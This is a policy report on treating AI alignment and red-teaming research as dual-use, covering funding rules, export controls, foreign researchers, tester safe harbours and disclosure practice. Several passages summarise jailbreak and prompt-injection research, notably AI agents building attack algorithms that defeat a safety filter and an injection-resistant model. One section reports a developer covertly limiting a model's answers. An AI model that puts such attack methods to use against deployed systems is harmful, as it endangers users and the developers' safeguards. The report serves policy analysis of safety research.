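De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they looked at the older, public patents on which the secret ones had built. They compared 1,313 of these older patents with 3,176 similar patents that had led to public inventions. While the secrecy orders were in force, the older patents behind secret inventions produced about 40% fewer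 follow-on inventions. The difference continued after the government lifted the orders, which had lasted about four years on average. Companies outside the defence industry also patented less in these areas, so the fall wasn't just a change in how military contractors filed their patents.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the more than 11,000 secrecy orders that the patent office issued during the Second World War, covering roughly one patent filing in 25. Companies that received many orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Patents that stayed secret for a long time also led to fewer later inventions. But the policy seems to have achieved its purpose, since new technical terms in the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in print until after the war.

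These studies support both sides, since secrecy kept sensitive technology from the public and also slowed later work. Gross reports that large companies suffered less than others, which fits the worry that restrictions would favour the leading AI developers.

The 40% figure probably overstates the effect of AI researchers withholding some attacks. A secrecy order delays the patent as well as the publication, and in wartime it could keep a product off the market, so inventors also lost money. A researcher who withholds a set of jailbreaks loses much less and can still publish the idea behind them. It is also unclear whether a fall in follow-on work would make AI less safe, because the missing work would include stronger attacks as well as better defences. De Rassenfosse and colleagues did not need to separate the two.

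### Rediscovery by AI agents

The timeline gave others a year to find the flaw, but in ordinary software others can now find the same flaw within a few days. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, the Linux developer Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw to the kernel team before the team could finish a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in the same discussion that perhaps a third of valid security flaws are reported more than once. Another participant reported that some groups sending duplicates were using language models.

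ROI AI (2026), however, replied that it had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. That is one reporter's experience with one project, while the maintainers see reports from many people. Both kinds of evidence are informal, and neither concerns flaws in AI models.

*Claudini* comes closer to the case in question. It gave AI agents a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and had them design better ones. The best earlier algorithm beat an open safety filter from OpenAI 48% of the time, and the best new one beat it 80% of the time. Attacks that the agents developed on unrelated models also worked every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier method worked 82% of the time. The two most successful agents, one using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the other the Chinese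 model Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same algorithmic idea.

The agents relied heavily on published work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only one earlier algorithm and access to the internet, its best error score was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library (lower is better). Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods. Supporters of restriction can reasonably say that each new paper gives such agents more to work with. Those who favor publication can answer that the existing library is public and was enough to produce better attacks, so restricting new papers may come too late to prevent much.

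*Claudini* describes the potential for serious misuse as limited, partly because its attacks need access to a model's internal numbers. Most commercial systems don't give users that access, so the method can't be used on them directly. It can be used on models with released weights, which nobody can fix after release.

AI agents may also shorten the time it takes to find a fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. They also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a method. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea and cost about $4 an hour,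 compared with $150 for a person.

The comparison favored the agents, which could test about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. Finding a method for a small model is also only part of repairing a commercial one, because the developer must then check that the fix works in use and doesn't block too many harmless requests. An attacker has less to check, so rediscovery may speed up more than repair.

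Telling the developer first gains less time if others are likely to find the flaw soon. Suppose a fix takes 18 days and others would find the flaw in 5. Immediate publication exposes users for 18 days, and a private report exposes them for 13. The private report is still better, but waiting 90 days to publish would make little sense, because for most of that time attackers would know about the flaw without the public knowing. Himanshu Anand, a security expert quoted by The Decoder, argues that the 90-day custom is based on the mistaken assumption that the person who finds a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it.

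Shorter delays are a problem for software that users have to update themselves. Bagnall points out that language models make it easier to work out an attack from a patch or an announcement, so it matters more that everyone installs the fix at the same time. The owners of AI agents built on downloaded models won't all do that, and the more slowly they update, the stronger the reason to withhold the working attack for a while after the patch comes out.

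Withholding an attack protects people who never update only until someone else finds it. In the timeline, withholding the attack kept attackers away from released weights for 12 of the 36 months. If agents could find the same flaw in 5 days, withholding it would delay attackers by 5 days, and other researchers would lose the chance to check the finding and build on it.

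## What would a dual-use label do to research funding?

A dual-use label would probably cost an alignment group little of its civilian funding, because the main rules that exclude military work from civilian programmes depend on a project's purpose. In Europe the label might even bring in money, since the EU is opening more of its research budget to technology with military uses. The conditions that funders attach to sensitive work, such as security plans, checks on partners and approval before publication, would be a greater burden than lost funding. No known funder has applied a dual-use label to alignment research as a field, so most of the evidence comes from rules on technology in general.

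### Civil-only funding in the EU

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, funds only civilian research, apart from some recent exceptions for young companies. According to the European Commission's *Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021), applicants can still get a grant for dual-use technology if they intend it for civilian use. Military organisations can also take part, but only in the civilian research. For example, a navy could join a project on maritime security because many navies also do search and rescue.

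Applicants must declare on the standard application form, quoted in *Is developing materials for defence purposes an eligible topic for MSCA* (2024), that their proposal is exclusively civilian and that they will follow the rules on any dual-use items. Reviewers check the civilian focus when they assess the proposal, and the Commission can check it again during the project.

A team in Munich that wanted to harden AI office assistants would therefore qualify. If the EU later put trained attackers on its control list, the team would still qualify but would have to get any export licence it needed. It would become ineligible if it proposed to protect a military drone's recognition system, whether or not the method was labelled dual-use. The label would mainly give reviewers a reason to ask what a project is for. Applicants with a general robustness project and no particular user in mind could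 find that awkward to answer, though most could probably name a civilian user.

The programme that replaces Horizon Europe in 2028 may be much more favourable to dual-use work. In June 2026 the member states agreed most of their negotiating position, set out in the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026). They want a "dual-use by design" approach, in which some calls for proposals would be reserved for dual-use technologies and open calls could also support dual-use work. They would also let the European Innovation Council, which backs young technology companies, fund work with a defence focus up to a cap.

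None of this is law yet. On 10 November the European Parliament's research committee adopted its own position, which would raise the budget from €175 billion to €200 billion (*EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The full Parliament still has to approve that position, and talks can't start until the member states settle theirs, including the overall level of funding.

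Members of the committee raised concerns about mixing civilian and military research when the Commission presented its proposal in October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of ‘Horizon Europe’ 2028-2034 proposal*. The European University Association, which has more than 900 members and affiliates, wants dual-use work kept to clearly identified calls with strong safeguards. It is particularly worried about the part of the programme that funds basic science (EUA, 2026). By contrast, a forthcoming study described in European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) suggests the EU should consider prioritising technologies with both civilian and military applications.

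If the member states get what they want, an alignment group could qualify for more funding calls by describing its work as dual-use, but these calls use the term in its military sense. A system that finds jailbreaks in shopping assistants might be useful to criminals but not to an army. A dual-use label could then bring the group that built it closer scrutiny without making it eligible for any new funding.

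### Civil clauses at German universities

Some German universities have their own rules against military research, known as civil clauses. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation, counts about 60 universities with one. It also lists five states that have, or once had, a civil clause in their higher-education law.

The Technical University of Berlin adopted its rule in 1991, when its academic senate decided that the university should do no arms research (Senat von Berlin, *Zivilklausel und Freiheit von Forschung und Lehre*, 2026). According to another answer from the Senat von Berlin, the university was continuing restrictions the Allies had imposed and responding to its own role in arms research before and during the Second World War.

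The University of Paderborn's clause was stricter, committing research, teaching, study and knowledge transfer exclusively to "civilian and peaceful purposes". *Civil Clause (Zivilklausel)* (2026), by the student union AStA Paderborn, says that the university's senate was due to vote on 8 July on whether to replace the clause with a statement that the university contributes to a peaceful and democratic society.

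Bavaria has gone further and forbidden its universities to have civil clauses. *Zum Abschuss freigegeben* (Stemmler, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the state's constitutional court let that ban stand but rejected rules that would have forced universities to cooperate with the armed forces. The court explained that the ban only prevents a university from using a civil clause to stop inventors from putting their own results to military use. It doesn't let the military take researchers' results without their permission.

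The same alignment project could therefore be acceptable at one German university and not at another. A method for hardening AI office assistants has a civilian purpose and should be acceptable almost anywhere. But Paderborn's strict civil clause also covered knowledge transfer, so a group there that helped an arms company adapt the method might have broken the rule. In Munich, the university couldn't use a civil clause to stop the group. No German university is known to have rejected an alignment project under a civil clause, so this comparison rests only on the wording of the rules.

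The trend is towards looser rules. In May, Germany's university heads said they were ready to face the challenges of security-relevant research and asked for support (HRK, *Sicherheitsrelevante Forschung und Entwicklung*, 2026).

### Conditions attached to grants

Canada is the clearest example of a government restricting sensitive research through its grants. *Research Security in Canada and Foreign Jurisdictions*, by the Canadian research organisation CCA, describes a 2023 policy that covers 11 sensitive technology areas and a list of named research organisations. Researchers who want federal money to advance one of those areas can't have an active affiliation with a listed organisation, or take funding or in-kind support from one. The whole team must comply, but only people with named roles on the application have to sign a statement.

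These restrictions depend on a researcher's ties to listed organisations, not on citizenship, so a foreign doctoral student in Toronto with no such ties could work on a funded attacker model. The policy also doesn't require researchers to get government approval to publish. A small group would mainly have to check everyone's affiliations, which might take a few days a year.

Canada has separate guidelines for research with outside partners. Applicants have to consider a partner's motives, plan how they will protect their data and agree on the partner's intended use of the findings. An alignment group would probably benefit from asking about intended use, since a company that pays for an attacker model could use it to test its own product or a competitor's.

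If a funding application involves a technology on Australia's national critical-technologies list, the country's main research council considers a range of risk factors. When the council finds a possible risk, security agencies may become involved and the university has to supply a plan for dealing with it. A dual-use label for alignment research could likewise prompt a review of the project rather than a ban.

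The EU may add similar duties. The Council of the EU wants the Commission to provide a framework that could include a security self-assessment and an initial security management plan from the applicant. The Council defines research security broadly, to include the risk that knowledge reaches foreign armies and that foreign pressure leads researchers to censor themselves. Results would have to be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", which leaves a lot of discretion to the officials who write each funding call.

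US funders set very different terms. DARPA has to approve publications from SABER, its programme of attacks on battlefield AI, and that requirement can also take the work outside the export-control exclusion for fundamental research. The federal policy on dangerous biology goes further, since researchers can lose funding for up to five years, but it doesn't apply to adversarial training.

The effects of a broader federal policy, the 2021 memorandum NSPM-33, are harder to assess. In a letter to Issues in Science and Technology, a professor of public policy at Ohio State University complains that it extended security controls even to basic research while guidance on applying it remained vague. The professor fears that people will avoid international projects so they don't appear to be helping a rival country. The letter gives no count of abandoned projects, but a small group that can't afford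 a lawyer has good reason to avoid a foreign partner when it doesn't understand the rule.

### Defence money for robustness

Defence agencies already fund some of this research. Examples include the $10 million requested for DARPA's GARD programme in fiscal 2024 and BAE Systems' $3.9 million SABER contract. GARD was much more open than SABER, so a group can't judge from military funding alone how freely it could publish.

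European defence money is newer and less specific. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) allows the Accelerator, the EU's programme for innovative start-ups, to fund companies whose technology has potential military uses, as long as the work advances a civilian use. A related scheme can help companies developing critical defence technologies to expand.

Firms can apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million, and AI is one of the eligible areas, according to The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*. In June the EU also opened a €100 million call for defence companies that want to expand, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026). None of this money is specifically for robustness or red-teaming. A university group planning a company could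 apply to the Accelerator before founding it, but would have to found it before signing the funding agreement.

Ownership can also disqualify an applicant. The defence scheme excludes companies controlled by most non-European countries, or by businesses based there, unless the government of the country where the company is established approves guarantees that protect European security interests. An alignment start-up in Paris with an American parent company would need such guarantees. For dual-use projects in the Accelerator, the Commission can limit a call to companies based in the EU, or in the EU and selected partner countries. These restrictions don't apply to the EU's ordinary civilian grants, so a company would face them only if it applied for the new money.

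Some researchers object to military funding altogether. In Scientists for Future's *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (2026), a group of German academics warns that this funding could bring secrecy and publication bans, let military funders influence research topics and encourage researchers to censor themselves. They want most military research to take place outside public universities, and universities to study military misuse and dual use openly.

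SABER's control over publication and focus on attacks support the first two warnings, but GARD is evidence that the outcomes they describe are not inevitable. The claim about self-censorship is harder to test because it is hard to count papers that researchers chose not to write.

The academics' proposed division would suit much alignment research. Universities could keep testing chatbots and publishing the results, while military laboratories tested weapons. It would work less well for image recognition, where the same method may protect both a car and a drone.

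### How private funders choose projects

Private funders can ignore most of these grant conditions, though export law applies regardless of who funds the research. They can also decide which kinds of dual use concern them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, says in *AI Safety Research* that it does not pursue research that improves safety "as a result of improving a model's underlying general capabilities". CAIS applies this rule to its own research, but a funder could easily adopt it.

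For example, a project that made models more honest without making them smarter would pass under the rule. A 2025 study by CAIS researchers and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so a developer can't count on getting honesty just by building a better model. Adversarial training would probably pass too, since several experiments have found that it has little effect on models' ordinary abilities.

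Training from human feedback is a harder case. It probably sped up the industry, but it might satisfy a literal reading of CAIS's rule because its safety benefits came from teaching models what people prefer, not simply from making them more capable. A funder worried about the speed of AI development would also have to consider commercial effects.

The rule doesn't screen for malicious use, and CAIS has helped to produce several well-known attack studies. It lists work on attacks that transfer between language models, HarmBench (the set of harmful requests that Capital One's researchers used), and AgentHarm, a public set of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents. AgentHarm reported that simple jailbreak templates worked on agents and left their abilities intact. A funder that refused every project with an obvious malicious use might have turned down all three, even though developers need such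 tests to check whether their defences work.

CAIS researchers sometimes address misuse in their papers. In a 2026 study of what they call functional wellbeing in AI models, they noted that someone could reverse their method to make models worse off, and advised against such research without strong support from the community. Adding a warning like this takes almost no money or effort, but it can't stop anyone who wants to ignore it.

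Open Philanthropy, a major private funder of AI safety research, has asked for more demanding tests of dangerous abilities, both to show that a serious risk exists and to rule one out. A researcher may have to push a model hard to show that it can help with a cyber-attack, and a successful result may itself be sensitive. A broad misuse label could therefore discourage some of the work this funder most wants.

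Private funders seldom publish the applications they turn down, so it is hard to tell how often they reject a project because of possible misuse. No known breakdown of AI safety funding gives a share for adversarial robustness, so nobody can say how much of this research would continue on private money if public funders withdrew.

### A budget for five people

No known study has measured what security duties cost an AI safety group, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose a group has five researchers who each cost $120,000 a year, including benefits. It spends another $150,000 on computing and $50,000 on travel and other expenses, for a total of $800,000 a year.

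In a light version of the rules, the group fills in forms, checks its partners and takes some legal advice, as a Canadian group might. In a heavy version, it also needs export licences and must store its attacker models securely. It employs a half-time compliance officer to handle the paperwork, and one researcher loses three months of useful work waiting for a licence. Lawyers charge $500 an hour in both versions.

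| Extra yearly cost | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | None | $60,000 |
| Legal advice | $10,000 (20 hours) | $40,000 (80 hours) |
| Secure storage and access records | None | $40,000 |
| Researchers' time on compliance | $12,000 (2% of their time) | $30,000 (5% of their time) |
| Researcher waiting for a licence | None | $30,000 |
| **Total** | **$22,000** | **$200,000** |
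| **Left for research** | **$778,000** | **$600,000** |

The light version takes less than 3% of the budget, which most groups could absorb. The heavy version takes 25%, of which $140,000 is new spending and the rest is lost time. To pay the $140,000 out of its present budget, the group would have to give up nearly all of its computing, or one of its five researchers and $20,000 of other spending. To do as much research as before, it would need a grant 25% larger.

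The heavy version would raise the cost of each unit of research by about a third (800 ÷ 600 = 1.33). That is less than the smaller estimates of the increase under the laws on dangerous pathogens, about 1.5-fold for Ebola and 3.7-fold for anthrax. Those laws involve secure biological laboratories, and some of the increase may have had other causes, so the comparison shows only that a rise of a third is not wildly high.

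The result depends most on how much of the new spending is fixed. A laboratory with 50 people and an $8 million budget might spend three times as much on compliance as the group of five, or $420,000. That would be about 5% of its budget, compared with 17.5% for the smaller group. A funder could reduce the difference by paying for a compliance office or secure computing that several small groups could share.

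The heavy version would apply only if the group kept or shared material that needed protection. A team that studied public models and published everything might have few duties beyond those in the light version. A small team might choose that kind of project because it was cheaper, and leave the strongest attackers to large companies and defence contractors. But it could also take on protected work for the defence money, since a contract the size of BAE's would cover its present budget for almost five years.

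## What would controls do to the people who do safety research?

Controls on attack methods and models would probably hinder foreign researchers and independent testers most, because both groups need someone else's permission to work. A foreign national may need a licence to see an unpublished attacker model, and an outside tester needs an account that the developer can close. Large laboratories could comply more easily, since they own the models and can pay for lawyers. Most of the evidence is indirect, because no government is known to have controlled alignment research as a field.

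### Foreign researchers

A rule based on nationality would affect a large part of the American AI workforce. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 by the leading conference NeurIPS. Among those working at US institutions, only 31% had earned their first degree in the United States, while 27% had earned it in China, 11% in Europe and 11% in India. CSET's older *Voices of Innovation* similarly found that 70% of leading AI researchers in the country were foreign-born or foreign-educated. When Meta unveiled its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, all 11 researchers it named as joining were immigrants, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*).

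These figures overstate how many people would need a licence. Many foreign graduates have since become US citizens or permanent residents, and the deemed-export rule doesn't treat either group as foreign. The figures also cover AI research in general, and no known count shows what share of the people working on alignment or red-teaming are foreign nationals.

But a rule that covers a minority of researchers can still affect most teams. Suppose half of the 69% of researchers with a foreign first degree still count as foreign nationals, or about 35% of all researchers. If they were spread across teams at random, about 88% of five-person teams would include at least one (1 − 0.65⁵).

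A team of mixed nationality that built a controlled attacker would have to store it separately, log who opened it and work out before each meeting who could hear the results. Colleagues from different countries might also have different access, so someone could design an experiment and then have to leave the room when the others discussed why it failed. Anthropic's foreign staff went through a cruder version of this in June, when they lost access to the company's newest models. A small group might well decide it was simpler to keep foreign students off such projects.

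Official suspicion has already made life harder for Chinese researchers in the United States. From 2018 they faced actual and proposed limits on student visas and long delays in renewing them. Prosecutors also brought several prominent cases against Chinese researchers, but many collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

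Few of the established researchers left, however. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had earned their first degree in China and worked at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, so even a small number of departures can matter.

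The United States seems to have more trouble attracting new people. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of top authors at US institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. China had also become a much larger source of talent. By 2022, 47% of top researchers had taken their first degree there, compared with 18% in the United States, according to Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership*.

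American policy does not explain all of this. The pandemic stopped travel in both directions, and Chinese companies and universities became much better places to do AI research. Still, the pattern suggests that a new control would lead the United States to lose more future students than current staff. That loss would be easy to miss at first because it would not show up as resignations.

### Testers outside the companies

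Fear of losing an account or being sued already deters some people from testing AI models. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven developers and drew on their own experience as testers. The terms of service generally banned jailbreaking, with little or no exception for research, and let companies close accounts without giving a reason. The group knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often, and repeatedly shut out an artist who was studying whether its system copied other people's work. Replacing suspended accounts can soon cost hundreds of dollars.

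A developer could also try to sue under US laws against unauthorised computer access or bypassing copyright protections. Longpre and colleagues mostly cite threats against ordinary security researchers and don't identify an AI developer that has sued a safety tester. The threat of losing an account is therefore better documented, and it can be serious for someone whose other research all depends on that account.

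Some testers told the group that they had waited for others to go first, or had chosen milder attacks than the ones that worried them most. Some said they had shared their findings only with close contacts. Much of the work focused on Meta's Llama models, partly because anyone could download the weights and test them without an account that could be banned.

This evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do such work, so it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred completely. The discussions are good evidence that some testers hold back, but not of how many. Concern was fairly widespread, since more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer yet offered full protection.

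More systematic evidence comes from companies' published rules for reporting flaws. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for such rules at 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI flaws at all. Companies that did mention them were much happier to hear about stolen data than about jailbreaks:

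| Type of flaw | Times policies accepted it | Times policies excluded it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure answers | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers | 1 | 6 |

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. That makes some sense for a programme that pays for each repair. But the exclusion leaves anyone who finds a dangerous jailbreak with nowhere obvious to send it, and often without the legal protection that comes with an accepted report.

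Policies that mention AI protect researchers more often. About two-thirds contained a safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for people who follow the rules, compared with 18% of other policies. But they were also more likely to limit who could take part (38% against 28%). These limits often excluded people from certain countries or people affected by export controls, so a new control on AI attacks would probably lead companies to exclude more testers.

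Some of the companies that Longpre and colleagues criticised have since changed their terms. OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety. In March 2026 it opened a public programme that pays for reports of safety flaws, including prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). The programme does not cover ordinary jailbreaks, but researchers can apply to join private campaigns on particular harms. In one of these, OpenAI doubled the top reward for a universal jailbreak on biological risks to $50,000.

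Anthropic has moved in the same direction. According to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, it pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak and gives accepted testers free access to a version of its latest model. Testers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's general reporting policy welcomes jailbreak reports from anyone, but the company keeps "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher has acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had specifically objected to that condition.

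In January 2026 the reporting platform HackerOne (2026) published standard terms for any company to adopt. Companies that adopt them promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, and to support the researcher if someone else does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over their own programmes.

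Testers are better off than they were in 2024, particularly if they study a subject the company has chosen and are willing to apply first. Someone who wants to test a chatbot for political censorship has gained much less. None of these promises would help with an export control, because a company can waive only its own terms.

### Limits built into the model

A developer can also restrict researchers by limiting what its model will do for them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that it had limited the model's help with building frontier AI. The limits covered work such as setting up the first stage of training for a large language model, spreading training across many machines and designing AI chips. Anthropic worried that this help could speed up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards.

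Anthropic openly rerouted Fable 5 users' questions about hacking and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, but it hid the limits on AI development. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of the hidden methods, which included altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity and retraining a small part of the model. Users would have no way of knowing that Anthropic had made their answers worse.

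Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic estimated the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. They would rarely affect ordinary users, but an evaluator testing whether a model can speed up AI research has to ask for the kind of help the limits covered.

Suppose the evaluator sets 100 such tasks and the unrestricted model would complete 60 of them. If hidden limits apply to 30 tasks and cut success on those from 60% to 20%, the evaluator will count 48 successes (42 + 6) and understate what Anthropic's own staff can do with the unrestricted model. If the limits are visible, the evaluator can set the 30 tasks aside or ask for special access.

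A critic quoted in Zeff's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) raised this problem on behalf of the outside firms that test models for safety and reliability. Others saw the policy as an attempt to hold back competitors. Jeremy Howard of the non-profit Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and writes Interconnects, told readers he could no longer trust the best available model for work in his own field.

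Anthropic backed down within about a day and apologised. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that it had hidden the safeguard because it wanted to release the model quickly. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes longer, while a hidden safeguard can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic now openly sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and gives software developers a reason for each refusal.

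The visible version is better for evaluators, even if it blocks more harmless work by mistake. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. The hidden version may not have done much harm, since it was in place only briefly and nobody is known to have published a test result that it distorted. A university group studying jailbreaks probably would not have triggered it often, because Anthropic's examples all concerned large-scale training. A group that needed help training its own models might have had more trouble.

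### Cooperation between rival countries

Export controls are meant to keep useful technology from rivals, but a country may want its rivals to have good safety methods. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for AI research that rivals could share in a similar way. They ask whether working together would push AI capabilities forward, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets or give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by planting a hidden flaw. They judge two of the four areas they examined to be easier than the others:

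| Area | What countries might share | Main difficulty | Ease of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim, such as how much computing a training run used | Inspectors might learn about hardware or security | Easier |
| Protocols | Common safety standards and definitions of an AI incident | Governments might use the standards to favour their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Testing software or shared computing | People could use it to build more capable AI | Harder |
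| Evaluation | Test questions, red-teaming methods and joint tests | Partners might learn how to get more out of a model, or gain access to it | Harder |

Adversarial methods mostly belong in the last row of the table. To measure how much harm a model could do, testers have to get its best performance on a dangerous task, and the same techniques can make the model more useful. For example, telling a language model to think step by step improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A trained attacker such as GPT-Red is even harder to share, because a rival could use it to attack the agents it was meant to protect.

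Some adversarial work is much less sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues see limited risk in writing test sets together, and suggest that rivals could focus on topics such as false or biased answers, which don't involve military secrets. By the same reasoning, American and Chinese researchers could probably share stress tests on small open models, such as Baines and colleagues' experiment with the fictional shipping charter. They could also agree on how to count a successful jailbreak without sharing their best attackers. A control that covered all adversarial research would also stop these low-risk exchanges.

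American and Chinese researchers already work together more than their governments do. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers, and it remained so through 2022, the last year with complete data, despite the visa disputes and the pandemic. But a large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author, so a complete break with China would directly affect only a minority of them.

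These counts don't show how many joint projects the tensions prevented, and no known study has measured how US-China restrictions affected the output of AI safety researchers. The effect of a new control would depend largely on publication, since the fundamental research exclusion protects only work that a team is free to publish. Controls could therefore push international teams to publish too much or avoid the subject.

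### Would safety research move into a few companies?

Critics worry that controls would leave most safety research to the companies that build the largest models. Compliance costs support that concern, since large laboratories can more easily afford them. The June order on Anthropic's models supports it too, because the Commerce Department relaxed the order for the company's own staff and approved partners before anyone else. Officials understandably began with organisations they knew, and they would probably do the same under a permanent system.

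One reply is that the companies already have the models, the data and most of the computing power, so controls would take little from outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It finds that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When a developer gives outsiders deeper access, it usually negotiates a private contract and can strongly influence what they test, when they test it and what they publish. Reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) similarly judged the companies' external reviews to be "far from independent".

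Researchers have also been moving into companies, though no control on alignment research caused this. Of the 87 Chinese-origin researchers who stayed in the United States, 40 are professors and 41 now work for companies, many of whom came from universities.

The reply is convincing for work that needs a model's training data or unreleased versions, but much useful testing needs neither. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outsiders found in released systems, including jailbreaks in less widely spoken languages and ways to train away a model's safeguards through the developer's service. A company's safety team may not speak those languages or think of those attacks. Other groups experiment on open models they can download, as the *Claudini* team did when its agents invented new attacks.

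Controls on trained attackers or on private sharing would directly restrict safety research outside the AI companies, but leave the companies' access to their own models unchanged. This would further concentrate safety research in those companies. The size of the effect would depend on whether the rules covered published methods, which most outsiders use.

Some people might welcome the change, because fewer copies of a dangerous attacker would exist and the companies that hold them have strong reasons to keep them safe. But those companies also have reasons to play down bad results. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to get deep access to confidential material under strict security. A company could then keep its attacker in-house while someone else checked how it was used. They consider the lowest of their four levels of auditing the peak of current practice, and the top two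 aren't yet feasible. The auditors would also need enough qualified staff, and an export control could require licences for the foreign nationals among them.

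## Which rules short of export licensing could limit misuse?

Researchers and companies already have several ways to limit who gets a working attack without asking a government for permission. Most are voluntary and quicker than getting a licence, but they work only on people willing to follow them. A draft treaty from 2025 would go much further and ban some AI research outright.

### Telling the developer first

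In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the developer and holds back the details until an agreed date. This is simplest when only one company's model has the flaw.

But many attacks work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Someone who finds a flaw therefore has to contact each developer separately. The reporting forms range from 7 fields in one of OpenAI's to 53 at MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

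Longpre and colleagues built a single form to replace this, after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations. It has six required questions and can send the answers to every developer, security agency and flaw database the finder selects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. It would also be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to learn about flaws before developers fixed them.

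Developers using a shared form would also still work at different speeds. Suppose an attack works on products from eight companies, and each has an independent 90% chance of fixing it within 90 days. The chance that all eight finish in time is 43% (0.9⁸). If any company misses the deadline, the finder must either publish while some users are still exposed or wait for the slowest company.

Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 99.5% chance of keeping it. On that assumption, a report that 25 people read at one developer has a 12% chance of leaking (1 − 0.995²⁵). If 25 people read it at each of eight developers, the chance is 63%.

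Disclosure helps least with models whose weights have been released. Companies that host such a model can add a filter, but private copies will not get a fix, so an agreed publication date makes little sense for them.

### Publishing part of the work

Researchers can also publish an idea and its measured success rate while withholding the attack examples or the trained attacker. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, and the MLCommons team did it with its jailbreak benchmark. Researchers decide what to withhold unless an employer or sponsor decides for them.

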